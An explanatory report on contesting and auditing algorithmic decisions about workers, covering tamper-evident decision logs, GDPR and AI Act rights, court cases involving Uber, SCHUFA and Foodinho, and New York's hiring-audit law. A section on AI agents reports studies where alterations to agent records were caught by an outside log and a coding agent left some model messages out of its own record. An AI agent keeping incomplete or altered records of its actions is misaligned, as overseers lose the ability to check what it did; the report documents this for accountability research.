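The remedy is to add a secret random value, called a salt, to each record before hashing it. With a 32-byte salt, someone guessing the score would also have to guess which of 2^256 possible salts was used, and 2^256 is a number with 78 digits. Each record needs its own salt, because if they all shared one, the picker would learn it when she received her record and could again guess her colleagues' scores.

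Salts also let the employer disclose one record without revealing the rest. The picker receives her record, its salt and up to six hashes, and checks them against the root. She can't learn anything about her colleagues from the hashes, so she can't use them to find out why she ranked 47th. For that she would need the full ranking, with code numbers in place of names.

Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each record with its own key, so an employer can hand over the keys to three disputed records without revealing a thousand others. However, the software derives these keys from a key for the whole batch, so anyone who obtains the batch key can read every record in the batch.

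The employer can also delete a record without breaking the chain, by erasing the record and its salt when the agreed period ends and keeping only the hash. *aiAuthZ* does something similar by erasing the encrypted details of old entries, but it keeps the outcome of each decision, which may be the most sensitive part in a dismissal. Bindschaedler and colleagues caution that whether such erasure satisfies the GDPR depends on the circumstances, including whether the remaining data can still be linked to a person.

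### What tests on AI agents have measured

Most of the recent work on tamper-evident records concerns AI agents and other AI-assisted processes. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) describes a method that hashes a fixed set of fields for each event and signs the result. The method's computing overhead is similar to that of the hash chains and hash trees tested in 2026.

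| Test | Method | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures* | Hashed fields and a signature | 28.4 microseconds per event |
| Nakrani | Hash chain | 22.4 microseconds per event, against 0.24 for a plain list |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Chain, Merkle tree and lodged roots | About 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event |
| Nian and colleagues | Check and record before each action | 8.3 milliseconds per action |
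| Dai and colleagues | Second log outside the agent | 1.08 times the size of the agent's own records |

At 48 microseconds each, 240,000 records a day would take less than 12 seconds of computing. These figures come from different machines and mostly artificial workloads, so they can't be used to rank the methods, but they show that computing time is not a good reason to leave records unprotected.

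The outside log also helped expose most alterations. On 84 runs for which Dai and colleagues had fixed their rules in advance, comparing the two logs caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms. In an earlier round, the comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations, but under the exceptions agreed beforehand it also flagged 37 of 115 genuine records. Most of these false alarms had the same harmless cause, and further exceptions reduced them from 37 to one. An employer that compares its decision log with payroll for the first time should expect similar false alarms, and should agree with the council on how to investigate mismatches before anyone accuses a supervisor.

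An agent that an employer buys may not keep such records. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks, which are software for building agents, and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software itself. Even without tampering, one widely used coding agent omitted some of the model's messages from its record in 19 of 28 runs.

Article 12 of the AI Act requires automatic logs, but Bindschaedler and colleagues note that it doesn't prescribe cryptographic protection. A works agreement can require this protection, including for records of human decisions. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an open-source tool that puts people's approvals and waivers in the same hash chain as technical events. Such a chain could also include a supervisor's approval of a rota.

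None of these papers reports an employer using tamper-evident records for decisions about workers. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures* mentions industrial use, but in clinical and pharmaceutical work. *Pramana* (2026) comes closest to employment, proposing that each job applicant's assessment have its own chain of evidence, which the applicant or an auditor could use to contest the result. Some employers may already protect their records this way without publicly saying so, but workers would gain little unless someone outside management held the roots.

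## How a worker contests a single decision

On Monday 14 September, the hypothetical picker learned from an app message that she had three shifts the following week. The message gave no reason. She asked for a review on Wednesday, which left five days before the shorter week began to find out what had lowered her rank, show that it was wrong and get her shifts back.

Workers can't contest a decision if they don't know that software had a part in it. If a picker receives a notice that only lists three shifts, she might think that orders are slow. A useful notice would tell her that her score had fallen from 100 to 80, that the scheduler had used the score, and whom to contact by what date. The works council can agree the wording with management in advance. It can also send a request for review on her behalf, which may matter if she is on a temporary contract and doesn't want to seem difficult.

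### Scores that count as decisions

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, she can ask her employer for a copy of the personal data it holds about her, including her scans, her attendance and the score. She can do this no matter how automated the decision was. The rights to an explanation and to human review are harder to obtain, because they depend on Article 22, which covers decisions "based solely on automated processing". An analysis on Verfassungsblog (2023) identifies three conditions: there must be a decision about a person, automated processing alone must have produced it, and it must have legal effects or affect the person significantly.

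An employer may take such decisions only if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the worker has explicitly consented. Consent is a weak basis at work, because few employees feel free to refuse. An employer that relies on the contract must still let the worker contest the result and put her case to a person who can intervene.

The picker's employer would reply that a supervisor approved the rota, so the software decided nothing. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected a similar argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA after the credit agency involved. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. The agency argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant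 could not get an explanation from either company, because the agency would not have made a decision and the lender would not know how the score was calculated.

The SCHUFA ruling does not settle her case, because it involved two separate companies, while the warehouse both scores its pickers and sets their shifts. Its reasoning still fits her case well, because a supervisor who sees only names, scores and shifts, and approves 61 lines in 64 seconds, draws strongly on the score. The employer might do better to argue that losing two shifts in one week, which cost her 240 euros, is not significant enough for Article 22. A court would have to decide whether it is.

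### Uber's risk team in Krakow

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined human involvement most closely in three linked judgments of 4 April 2023 on the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one, four drivers challenged Uber's decision to deactivate their accounts permanently for alleged fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's analysis, reports Uber's defence that software flagged suspicious behaviour using dozens of rules and two members of a risk team then made the decision. Uber said its internal protocols required them to look at facts beyond the software's output.

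The lower court had accepted this, according to Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer. The appeal court disagreed, finding that Uber had failed to show that the team's work in Krakow was "much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted in WageIndicator's *April 2023*). Uber didn't explain how its staff had influenced the decisions. The court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted three of the drivers, and it had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had talked to a suspended driver before deciding.

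The fourth driver lost. Uber had interviewed that driver before the deactivation, and the court thought this made real human involvement plausible.

The result therefore depended on evidence of what the two employees had done. Having a protocol and two employees involved was not enough without that evidence, and an employer with proper decision records would have a much better defence. But the fourth driver's case also shows that holding a conversation can matter more under the law than making a good decision. An interviewer can listen to a worker and still confirm a mistake, and the worker then loses the protection of Article 22.

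The other two judgments concerned requests for information about how the companies' software matched drivers with passengers, set fares and estimated the probability of fraud. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on all three rulings, notes that the court granted most of the requests. That should help the picker, because it suggests that allocating work can affect people significantly enough to count. The companies had to disclose the factors used and their relative weight "at an aggregate level" (in translation), in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons. They could withhold some details to protect trade secrets, but not all information.

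Metikoš calls the Amsterdam rulings a partial victory because the court limited the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. In 2020 the Austrian data protection authority had granted a request for an explanation of a decision that was not fully automated. Metikoš prefers the authority's reading because software can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. The SCHUFA ruling, eight months after the Amsterdam rulings, narrowed this gap, but a manager who really weighs other evidence may still not owe the worker an explanation under the GDPR.

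### What Uber disclosed afterwards

The drivers won in court but did not immediately get their explanation. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, by ADCU, the union that supported them, reports that Uber responded only with more information about the human review, which the court had already dismissed as symbolic. Uber disclosed nothing meaningful about the profiling, the factors or the logic behind the deactivations.

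According to Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023), the Amsterdam District Court found on 5 October 2023 that Uber had not sufficiently explained its decisions about two drivers, from Britain and Portugal, but had done so for a third. The penalties for non-compliance had reached 584,000 euros and were growing by 4,000 euros a day. The judge thought Uber might be "deliberately trying to withhold certain information" to avoid revealing its business model.

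The Dutch fine of almost 825 million euros in August 2026 came from a different complaint. A French human rights association filed it in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French data protection authority. The regulators found that no human was involved when Uber's software suspended drivers suspected of fraud, or temporarily or permanently deactivated drivers with low ratings.

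Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber will appeal. The company denies ever automating permanent deactivations and calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Each of those drivers lost their income from the app.

A driver would have struggled to bring these cases alone. A union and a data rights group supported the Amsterdam claims, and the French complaint covered many drivers at once. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the summary of a new claim against Uber over pay and the allocation of rides, relies on data that drivers obtained through access requests. A works council can support individual workers on a smaller scale with a standard request letter and someone who can read the reply.

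### What an explanation must contain

An accurate explanation can still be useless to the person who receives it. In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a woman, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment had found her not creditworthy. The credit agency told her that it had given certain personal data "equal weighting" and sent her a score that suggested very good credit, so she could not work out why the company had turned her down.

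The CJEU held that people in her position have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must show which data the system used. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The explanation is required even when the system is complex.

The court also suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. For the picker, such an explanation might read as follows:

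> Your score fell from 100 to 80 because you missed the target of 100 items an hour on Tuesday and Thursday. On Tuesday, the software counted an hour when the conveyor had stopped. Without that hour, your score would have been 90.

This method lets the employer choose which difference to mention. The employer could also tell her, just as truthfully, that 60 more items on Tuesday would have given her a score of 90. She would blame herself and probably drop the complaint. Representatives should therefore ask that explanations include any known fault in the data, and check a few explanations against the decision records.

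The picker needs her data as well as the explanation, because only her daily scans can show whether Tuesday's 740 items were counted properly. The CJEU distinguished the right to understand the logic from the right to check that personal data are correct, and the second comes from the general right of access.

Her employer has a month to answer a GDPR request, and may take two more if the request is complex. If she sent one on 16 September, the reply could arrive on 16 October, almost three weeks after the short week ended. A works agreement could require the employer to send the explanation and the decision record within two working days, which is realistic if the software already produces the record.

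### Trade secrets and colleagues' scores

The supplier may regard the scoring rule as a trade secret. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU held that a company that wants to protect a secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also rejected an Austrian law that generally excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because the person's interest in access and the company's interest in secrecy must be weighed in each case.

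The same procedure applies to other people's data. An expert in the Austrian case wanted CK to receive a list of scores calculated under the same rule over a whole year, so that she could check her own score. The picker would similarly need other workers' scores to check her rank. The council members who may read the rankings under the model agreement could make the comparison for her without showing her anyone else's score.

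Going through an authority or court takes time. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the agency had not properly explained its assessment of CK, and the CJEU answered the remaining questions in February 2025. An employer should instead get the supplier's permission, when it buys the software, to disclose the scoring rule to affected workers and the council.

### Rights under newer laws

Newer laws cover some decisions in which a person took part, but each leaves other gaps.

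| Legal basis | What triggers it | What the worker can obtain | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15, general access | Processing of her personal data | A copy of the data, including her score | Colleagues' data, unless an authority or court allows disclosure |
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | A fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | An explanation and, where the decision is allowed, usually human intervention and a chance to contest it | Decisions that a person really weighed; minor effects |
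| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on a high-risk AI system's output, with significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Software that is not AI or not high-risk; many systems already on the market |
| Platform Work Directive, Articles 10 and 11 | A decision that a platform's automated system takes or supports | An explanation, a review and, for serious decisions, written reasons | Work outside digital labour platforms |
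| California's privacy rules, from 2027 | Technology that replaces or nearly replaces human judgement in a significant decision | Information on the logic and the outcome; sometimes an opt-out or a human appeal | Decisions with real human involvement; businesses outside the privacy law |

Article 86 of the AI Act fills part of the gap that Metikoš identified, because a decision can be "based on" a system's output even if a manager made it. Like the other high-risk rules, it will probably have little effect before December 2027. It also gives the worker only an explanation, so if she learns that the system used the wrong hour, she needs another law or an agreement to force a correction.

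Riders have stronger rights where governments have put the Platform Work Directive into national law. A human must make any decision to suspend or terminate an account. Leaked drafts of the Quality Jobs Act would extend this rule to dismissals outside platform work. The platform must give the rider written reasons for a serious decision by the day it takes effect, and the rider can discuss the facts with a contact person. The rider, or a representative where national law allows it, can demand a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks.

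If the decision infringed the rider's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making it, or pay compensation if correction is impossible. A rider who waits ten days before asking for a review may get a reply that is on time but comes after this deadline, so representatives should advise riders to ask at once.

In California, a worker will be able to ask how an automated system reached a significant decision about her, and the business will normally have 45 days to answer. She will also be able to opt out of the system, unless the business lets her appeal to a person with the authority to overturn the decision. A business doesn't have to offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the system only to allocate work and set pay, and the system works as intended and does not unlawfully discriminate. A Californian picker could therefore get an explanation for her three shifts but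 have no right under these rules to get them reconsidered.

### What a reviewer needs

Metikoš, citing European data protection guidelines, says that a reviewer must have both the authority and the competence to change the decision. At the warehouse, someone who can only forward complaints to head office would not qualify. Neither would a supervisor who may change single lines of the rota but must justify every change to a manager. That supervisor has formal authority but little practical power, because approving the whole rota needs no justification and is much easier.

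The reviewer also needs to see more than the score, because the picker's supervisor couldn't tell from it that the conveyor had stopped. The reviewer should use both the decision record and the worker's own account, and the employer should allow enough time to check one against the other. Twenty minutes might be enough for this case, including a phone call to the picker, but a disputed dismissal could take days.

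An independent reviewer is hard to find on a small site. The reviewer should not be the supervisor who approved the rota, or anyone whose bonus depends on the picking target. A manager from another warehouse could review cases, or one person from management and one from the works council could review them together. The Platform Work Directive protects people who oversee automated decisions from dismissal and discipline for doing their job. A works agreement should give reviewers the same protection, because someone who restores many shifts may become unpopular with management.

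### What a low rate of changes means

Suppose two warehouses each review 200 contested decisions in a year and change six of them, or 3%. Management at both could present the figure as proof that the software works well.

In the first warehouse, eight of the 200 decisions were wrong and reviewers corrected six. In the second, 60 were wrong and reviewers also corrected six. If they never changed a correct decision, the rate is simply the share of decisions that were wrong multiplied by the share of errors that reviewers caught:

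- First warehouse: 4% × 75% = 3%
- Second warehouse: 30% × 10% = 3%

Two workers are left with a wrong result in the first warehouse and 54 in the second. The rate of changes doesn't show this difference, so someone has to look at the decisions that reviewers upheld. If an independent person re-examined 20 of the 194 upheld decisions, chosen at random, they could expect to find five or six errors in the second warehouse and probably none in the first. A works council and an employer could share this work, which is modest at 20 careful re-examinations a year.

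The time spent on each case is another useful check. A reviewer who closes most cases in under a minute can't have read the record and spoken to the worker in those cases. Longer times prove less, particularly once reviewers know they are being timed. It also helps to record whether they opened the daily data, contacted the worker and gave a reason that fits the case. Identical reasons in forty files suggest that the reviewer copied them.

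A high rate of changed decisions is also ambiguous, because the software may be poor or workers may contest only the clearest mistakes. Contested cases should therefore be counted separately from routine approvals, such as approval of the weekly rota. A target for the rate would be a mistake, because reviewers could meet it by changing decisions that were right.

### AI scores in British call centres

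Research from British call centres suggests that being able to challenge a score also affects how workers feel about it. Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, surveyed more than 700 workers in November 2025 and interviewed union representatives from eight call centres. In telecommunications and finance, 81.3% of agents had their voices constantly recorded, which typically includes sentiment analysis, software that estimates the emotions in a conversation.

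Supervisors used to listen to a sample of calls, while the software can score all of them. Employers say this is more consistent, and a score based on more calls should depend less on one bad call. But some workers reported unexplained drops in their scores. Representatives suspected that the software penalised accents or disadvantaged neurodiverse employees, although managers and suppliers typically said it assessed only the technical content. The representatives said these scores can change variable pay by up to 40%.

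In some of the call centres, an employee can ask a manager to review a badly scored call, but in others this is difficult. Many managers seemed to have a limited understanding of the algorithms, so a manager with the authority to correct a score might not know when to do so. Pannini and Benassi found that feelings about the software appeared less negative where workers could more easily challenge scores and managers could correct the AI's mistakes.

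This finding comes from the interviews with representatives, and the survey did not measure the effect of introducing a review. Call centres with a good review procedure may also have better managers or stronger unions, which could explain the difference. The result is still plausible, because a worker who can get a wrong score corrected has less to fear from it. But workers could feel better without the scores becoming more accurate, since an employer could improve morale with a sympathetic reviewer who rarely changes anything.

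### Correction and appeal

Suppose the picker's reviewer discovers the conveyor stoppage on Friday 18 September, and the employer reruns the scheduler, leaving out the stopped hour for all 61 pickers. If the new ranking gives her a fourth shift, a colleague may lose one after arranging childcare for it. It would be fairer to leave the colleague's shifts alone and either pay the picker the 120 euros she would have earned or offer her an extra shift. The employer should also add the correction to her record and send it to anyone else who uses the score. The works council needs to know about the faulty setting, because the other pickers may not have complained.

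The GDPR also gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected, but this would be of limited help to her. She did scan 740 items on Tuesday, and 80 is the score that the rule produces, so management could argue that there is nothing to correct. She should therefore contest the use of the stopped hour, and ask for correction only of facts that are wrong, such as a missing scan.

If the reviewer refuses to change the decision, the worker needs someone outside management to appeal to. In Germany, she can complain to the works council. If the council considers the complaint justified and the employer disagrees, the conciliation committee can decide, except on legal claims such as unpaid wages, which go to the labour court. In a unionised American workplace, the union can usually file a grievance under the contract and take it to an outside arbitrator.

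She could also complain to the data protection authority, which costs nothing but may take years, as the French Uber drivers found. An authority can order the employer to comply and can fine it, but she would normally have to go to court for compensation. Her representatives should check the deadline for suing as soon as she complains, because an internal review does not usually extend it. For example, Germany's three-week limit for challenging a dismissal keeps running even if the employer has promised to answer her complaint in four weeks.

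## How records are audited for patterns across a workforce

The picker's complaint exposed a faulty setting because a conveyor had stopped for an hour and she asked why her score had dropped. Other faults leave every record looking normal. Suppose the scheduler takes shifts from part-timers twice as often as from full-timers. Each part-timer who complains will get the plausible explanation that she missed the target and other pickers ranked higher. Nobody will notice the difference without comparing the records of both groups.

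Ranking workers makes faults in algorithmic decisions harder to see. *Data Laws at Work* (2025), an essay in the Yale Law Journal, points out that management software often judges workers by comparing them with each other rather than by whether they have done what the job requires. A warehouse picker can work just as she did last month and still drop ten places, with no mistake in her record. An audit can find such faults by checking a system or its records against stated rules. The auditor must be someone who did not make the decisions.

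### From the question to the second test

Suppose the works council suspects that part-timers lose more shifts. The council and the employer should first write down the question, such as "Last week, did part-time pickers lose a shift more often than full-time pickers, and if so, why?" If they only ask whether the scheduler is fair, each side can later pick the figures it likes. Testing many groups also makes a false alarm more likely. An auditor who runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰), even if the software treats everyone alike.

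The auditor needs the decision records, the full rankings and the settings, along with payroll data to check that no decisions are missing. Even complete records can be wrong. Cheon and Erickson (2025), in *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, studied Amazon warehouse workers for two years, interviewed 16 of them, and found discrepancies between the work the tracking system counted and the work people did. An auditor should therefore watch a few shifts and ask pickers what work their scanners don't record.

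The auditor must judge which workers to compare. It is reasonable to compare part-timers only with full-timers who have the same training and were available for the same shifts. But comparing only pickers with equal scores may hide the gap, because the score may cause it.

These are the results of the invented audit:

| Data | Part-timers who lost a shift | Full-timers who lost a shift | Chance of part-timers doing this badly or worse by luck |
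|---|---|---|---|
| One warehouse | 5 of 22 (23%) | 4 of 39 (10%) | 17% |
| Ten warehouses | 50 of 220 (23%) | 40 of 390 (10%) | Less than 0.01% |
| Ten warehouses, rerun without stoppages | 33 of 220 (15%) | 57 of 390 (15%) | About 50% |

At the picker's warehouse, part-timers lost shifts more than twice as often, but chance alone would produce such a gap about one time in six. The same percentages across ten warehouses would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The auditor still has to check that the gap appears at most of the ten, because one badly run site could account for all of it.

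The auditor then looks for the cause. Most part-timers work on Tuesdays, when the conveyors stop for maintenance. All ten warehouses use the supplier's default setting, which counts stoppages against the pickers. When the auditor reruns the week with stoppages left out, the gap almost disappears. The employer changes the setting and pays the people who lost shifts because of the old one. Three months later, the auditor repeats the test on new records.

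### How many records are enough

An auditor looking for individual errors doesn't have to read everything. If a share p of all decisions is faulty, a random sample of n decisions includes at least one faulty decision with this probability:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of decisions are faulty, a sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty decision. If 5% are faulty, 59 decisions are enough, but finding a fault that affects one decision in a thousand requires 2,995. The picker's warehouse makes 3,172 weekly shift decisions a year, so an auditor looking for a 1% fault would read fewer than a tenth of them. At 20 minutes each, that would still take about 100 hours. The auditor also has to recognise the fault, which is impossible if the record omits the stoppage.

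The sample must be drawn at random from the whole year. If a bad update spoiled a single week's decisions, a random sample of 299 would almost certainly include at least one of them. Reading all 61 records from each of five chosen weeks would cover 305 decisions, but would have only about a 10% chance of including the bad week.

Comparing groups takes far more data. Suppose an employer promotes 10% of men and 8% of women. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.8, the threshold in the "four-fifths rule". US federal guidelines introduced this rule of thumb in 1978. A ratio below 0.8 suggested that a selection procedure put a group at a disadvantage.

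To reliably detect a difference between promotion rates of 10% for men and 8% for women, an auditor needs data on about 3,200 men and 3,200 women. This assumes the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, meaning the test would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. With 100 people in each group, ten men and eight women would be promoted, and one fewer woman promoted would lower the ratio of women's rate to men's from 0.8 to 0.7. A single workplace rarely has enough people to settle such a question, so small employers need to pool their data with others that use the same software and settings.

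The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. In the picker's warehouse, 77% of part-timers and 90% of full-timers kept all their shifts. That ratio is 0.86, which passes the four-fifths rule, even though part-timers lost shifts 2.2 times as often. The council should insist on seeing both ratios.

### Foodinho's riders and the inspectors

Auditors can get the records in three main ways:

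| Route | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An inspector demands them | The employer can't lawfully refuse | Inspections are rare and often come after serious harm |
| Representatives negotiate access | Regular checks, before harm builds up | Access depends on bargaining power and the supplier's contract |
| Workers pool their own data | No need for the employer's agreement | Volunteers may not be typical, and the data are hard to use |

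Italy's data protection authority, Garante Privacy, has twice acted against Foodinho, the company that runs the Glovo delivery platform in Italy. The authority's *Abstract of Italian SA’s order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l* summarises the first case. Foodinho scored its riders to decide who could book time slots first, and a second system assigned the orders. The company had not told riders about this profiling or given them suitable means to contest the results. In June 2021 the authority fined it 2.6 million euros and ordered it to check regularly that its algorithms' results were fair and accurate.

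The second case began after Sebastian Galassi, a rider, died in a road accident while making a delivery in Florence in October 2022, and the press reported that the platform had disconnected his account. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), inspectors spent six days at the company between December 2022 and July 2023. They had employees open the platform in front of them, looked at the databases and copied the results.

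This let them check Foodinho's claim that riders were free to choose their slots. The company's figures showed that some slots in Rome and Milan were full every day, so riders with low scores could not get them. A rider who saw only a full slot in the app could not have known how often this happened, or to whom. In Florence, 45% of a rider's score depended on the number of orders delivered, 33% on customers' ratings, 17% on work at busy times and 5% on missed bookings.

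The company also submitted an expert report to show that people, not software, deactivated accounts. The inspectors found that the database query behind the report had selected only deactivations linked to a human operator's email address, so it could not have returned any automatic ones. The report counted 3,768 deactivations between 1 March and 20 December 2022, while the inspectors counted 6,369 for the whole year, or about 37% more per day. Staff or software also blocked accounts 53,861 times that year.

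Another part of the report used averages to argue that people could have checked all the documents of new riders. But the detailed data contained peaks well above the pace the experts themselves considered humanly possible. Neither result required anyone to falsify a record. An auditor should therefore write the query, or at least read it, and look at the busiest hours as well as the average.

In November 2024 the authority fined Foodinho five million euros. It ordered the company to give riders access to human intervention and to stop reducing work for those who decline orders. It also ordered the company to start checking the accuracy of its algorithms within 60 days and finish within another 90. Foodinho said it would not contest the corrective measures and would pay a reduced fine, and it received 90 more days to comply, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The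 Privacy Supervisor sanctions Foodinho for personal data breaches*.

The two cases show that inspectors with direct access can find out a lot, but that little may change between visits. Garante Privacy found that the company had made no significant change to its handling of riders' data since the 2021 order. If the riders' representatives had been able to see the results of the regular checks, they could have noticed the problem much sooner.

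### Access that representatives negotiate

Italian law gives unions a way to demand such access. Before an employer uses equipment that can monitor workers remotely, the Workers' Statute requires an agreement with union representatives or, failing that, permission from the labour inspectorate. Garante Privacy found that Foodinho had not followed this procedure. A union or works council whose agreement the employer needs can make regular audits one of its conditions.

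The model agreement for the warehouse lets two council members read every ranking. They can investigate a complaint this way, but they can't compare thousands of decisions by opening them one at a time. The council also needs the data in a form a statistician can analyse, the right to have the data matched with payroll, and a quarterly deadline for receiving them. If the two sides have appointed a permanent expert, that person could do the analysis.

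An auditor needs more than copies of the records, so the purchase contract should also require the supplier to explain the fields and let the auditor run test cases. It should also cover what happens to the records when the contract ends, because the employer may suddenly lose access to years of them. A small employer has little power to demand special terms, but its trade association could negotiate a standard clause for all its members.

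The supplier could also help solve the problem of small numbers, because it may hold comparable records from hundreds of warehouses. It could give an auditor the combined data without naming the customers. Unions with members at several of those warehouses could ask each employer to agree to this. The auditor would need to know which settings each warehouse uses, since two warehouses with the same scheduler but different targets are in effect using different rules.

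### Uber drivers who pooled their data

Workers can also assemble the data themselves. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examined Uber's pay in the United Kingdom with data from 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The drivers had authorised Worker Info Exchange, which campaigns for gig workers' data rights, to request their records from Uber under data protection law.

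Uber used to keep a fixed share of each fare, first 20% and later 25%. In February 2023 it began to introduce "dynamic pricing", under which the passenger's price and the driver's pay vary separately from trip to trip. Drivers could no longer see what the passenger had paid, so they could not check from the app whether Uber was keeping more of the fare. Uber also forbids them to ask passengers what they paid.

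The researchers, from the University of Oxford, worked with drivers and organisers for two years. A session with 15 drivers helped them decide what to measure, including the unpaid time between trips. Each driver's data typically came in 40 to 45 files. No identification number linked trips to payments, so the researchers matched the two by time.

Among the Uber drivers studied, average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, fell 14% between the year before dynamic pricing and the year after it, from £22.20 to £19.06, if working time includes waiting for a trip. Under Uber's definition, which excludes that waiting time, it fell 3%, from £37.01 to £35.91. Neither calculation deducts fuel, insurance or other costs. Of the 114 drivers with data for the whole period, 93 earned less per hour than before and 21 earned more.

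Uber's average share of the fare was still 25%, but its median share had risen to 29%, and on some trips it kept more than half. It took a larger share of expensive trips and sometimes lost money on others. So Uber's statement that its average share was stable was consistent with most drivers' sense that it was taking more. An audit that reported only the average would have missed the change.

The study also tested whether experience still helped drivers predict their pay. A statistical model trained on trips from 2022 predicted pay very poorly for trips in 2023. A model trained on 2023 trips did well on 2024 trips, so drivers may be able to learn the new patterns over time.

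Uber told the BBC that it did "not recognise the figures" and called some of the claims "totally false". According to the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*, Uber said drivers see their potential earnings before they accept a trip and get a weekly breakdown of what they and Uber received. This only partly answers the complaint about secrecy, because a weekly total doesn't show Uber's share of each fare.

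The sample is a better reason for caution. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that 258 volunteers are few among about 100,000 British Uber drivers, and that people who join such a project may have had more problems than others. They also can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing on hourly pay from the effects of changes in passenger demand or the number of drivers. Worker Info Exchange had an interest in the result, whether it commissioned the study, as the BBC reports, or was a partner in it, as the researchers say. But the researchers published their code and data for others to check, and Uber could settle much of the dispute by letting an independent auditor repeat the analysis on data from all its drivers.

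An American project, *FairFare* (2025), collected records of 76,625 rides from 45 drivers to support a campaign for legislation. Passengers paid $24.71 on average, and drivers received $13.60 plus $2.82 in tips. The rest includes fees as well as Uber's income. Binns and colleagues report that the project influenced a Colorado law requiring platforms to show drivers the fare, distance and direction of a ride before they accept it.

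This route is slow and takes a lot of work. Platforms often resist the requests, and somebody has to safely store years of records of people's movements. Pickers could try it on a smaller scale by pooling their weekly scores and rotas. With 40 volunteers out of 61, they probably couldn't prove discrimination, but they might find that everyone who worked on Tuesday had lost points. Outside technical analysis can also help. EDRi's *Italian DPA’s €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers’ rights*, from a network of digital rights groups, says that the Italian inspectors confirmed what campaigners had found by analysing the Glovo app's data traffic.

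### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The audit is required even if no worker complains. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. Penalties start at $500, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

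The auditor has to compare people by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor does the same with the share of each group that scores above the median for everyone. If 55 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women score above it, the ratio for women is 45/55, or 0.82.

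The ratio at the median is easy to calculate and check, but it can miss disparities in who is selected. An employer that interviews only the top 5% of candidates may interview hardly any women, even if the ratio at the median looks acceptable. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules also leave open whether the audit covers only the tool or the whole decision process. An auditor who tests only the tool won't notice if recruiters ignore its recommendations for one group.

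In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who work for an auditing company, list data reliability and the inclusion of all demographic groups among the main difficulties they met. The city's rules let several employers pool their past data, which helps when numbers are small, but an employer that has used the tool before can rely on such an audit only if it contributed its own data.

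*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law does not require employers to act on a bad result. The law also lets employers judge whether it covers their software. Researchers found only 19 published audits in the first six months.

The most thorough search for published audits, *Null Compliance* by Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), produced a similar result. Student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, since some may not have used such tools and others may have decided that their tools had too little influence on hiring decisions to be covered. An employer's website doesn't show job applicants or regulators which of these cases applies.

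The city's enforcement has not closed this gap. In December 2025, State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, covering July 2023 to June 2025, that called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, but state auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 possible cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI, according to the Comptroller's summary, reproduced by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

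DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department agreed to most of the recommendations. The department has also become more active under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* told employers to expect more aggressive enforcement and mentioned additional money and staff. That forecast concerns the department's work in general, so it is too early to say that the hiring law works better.

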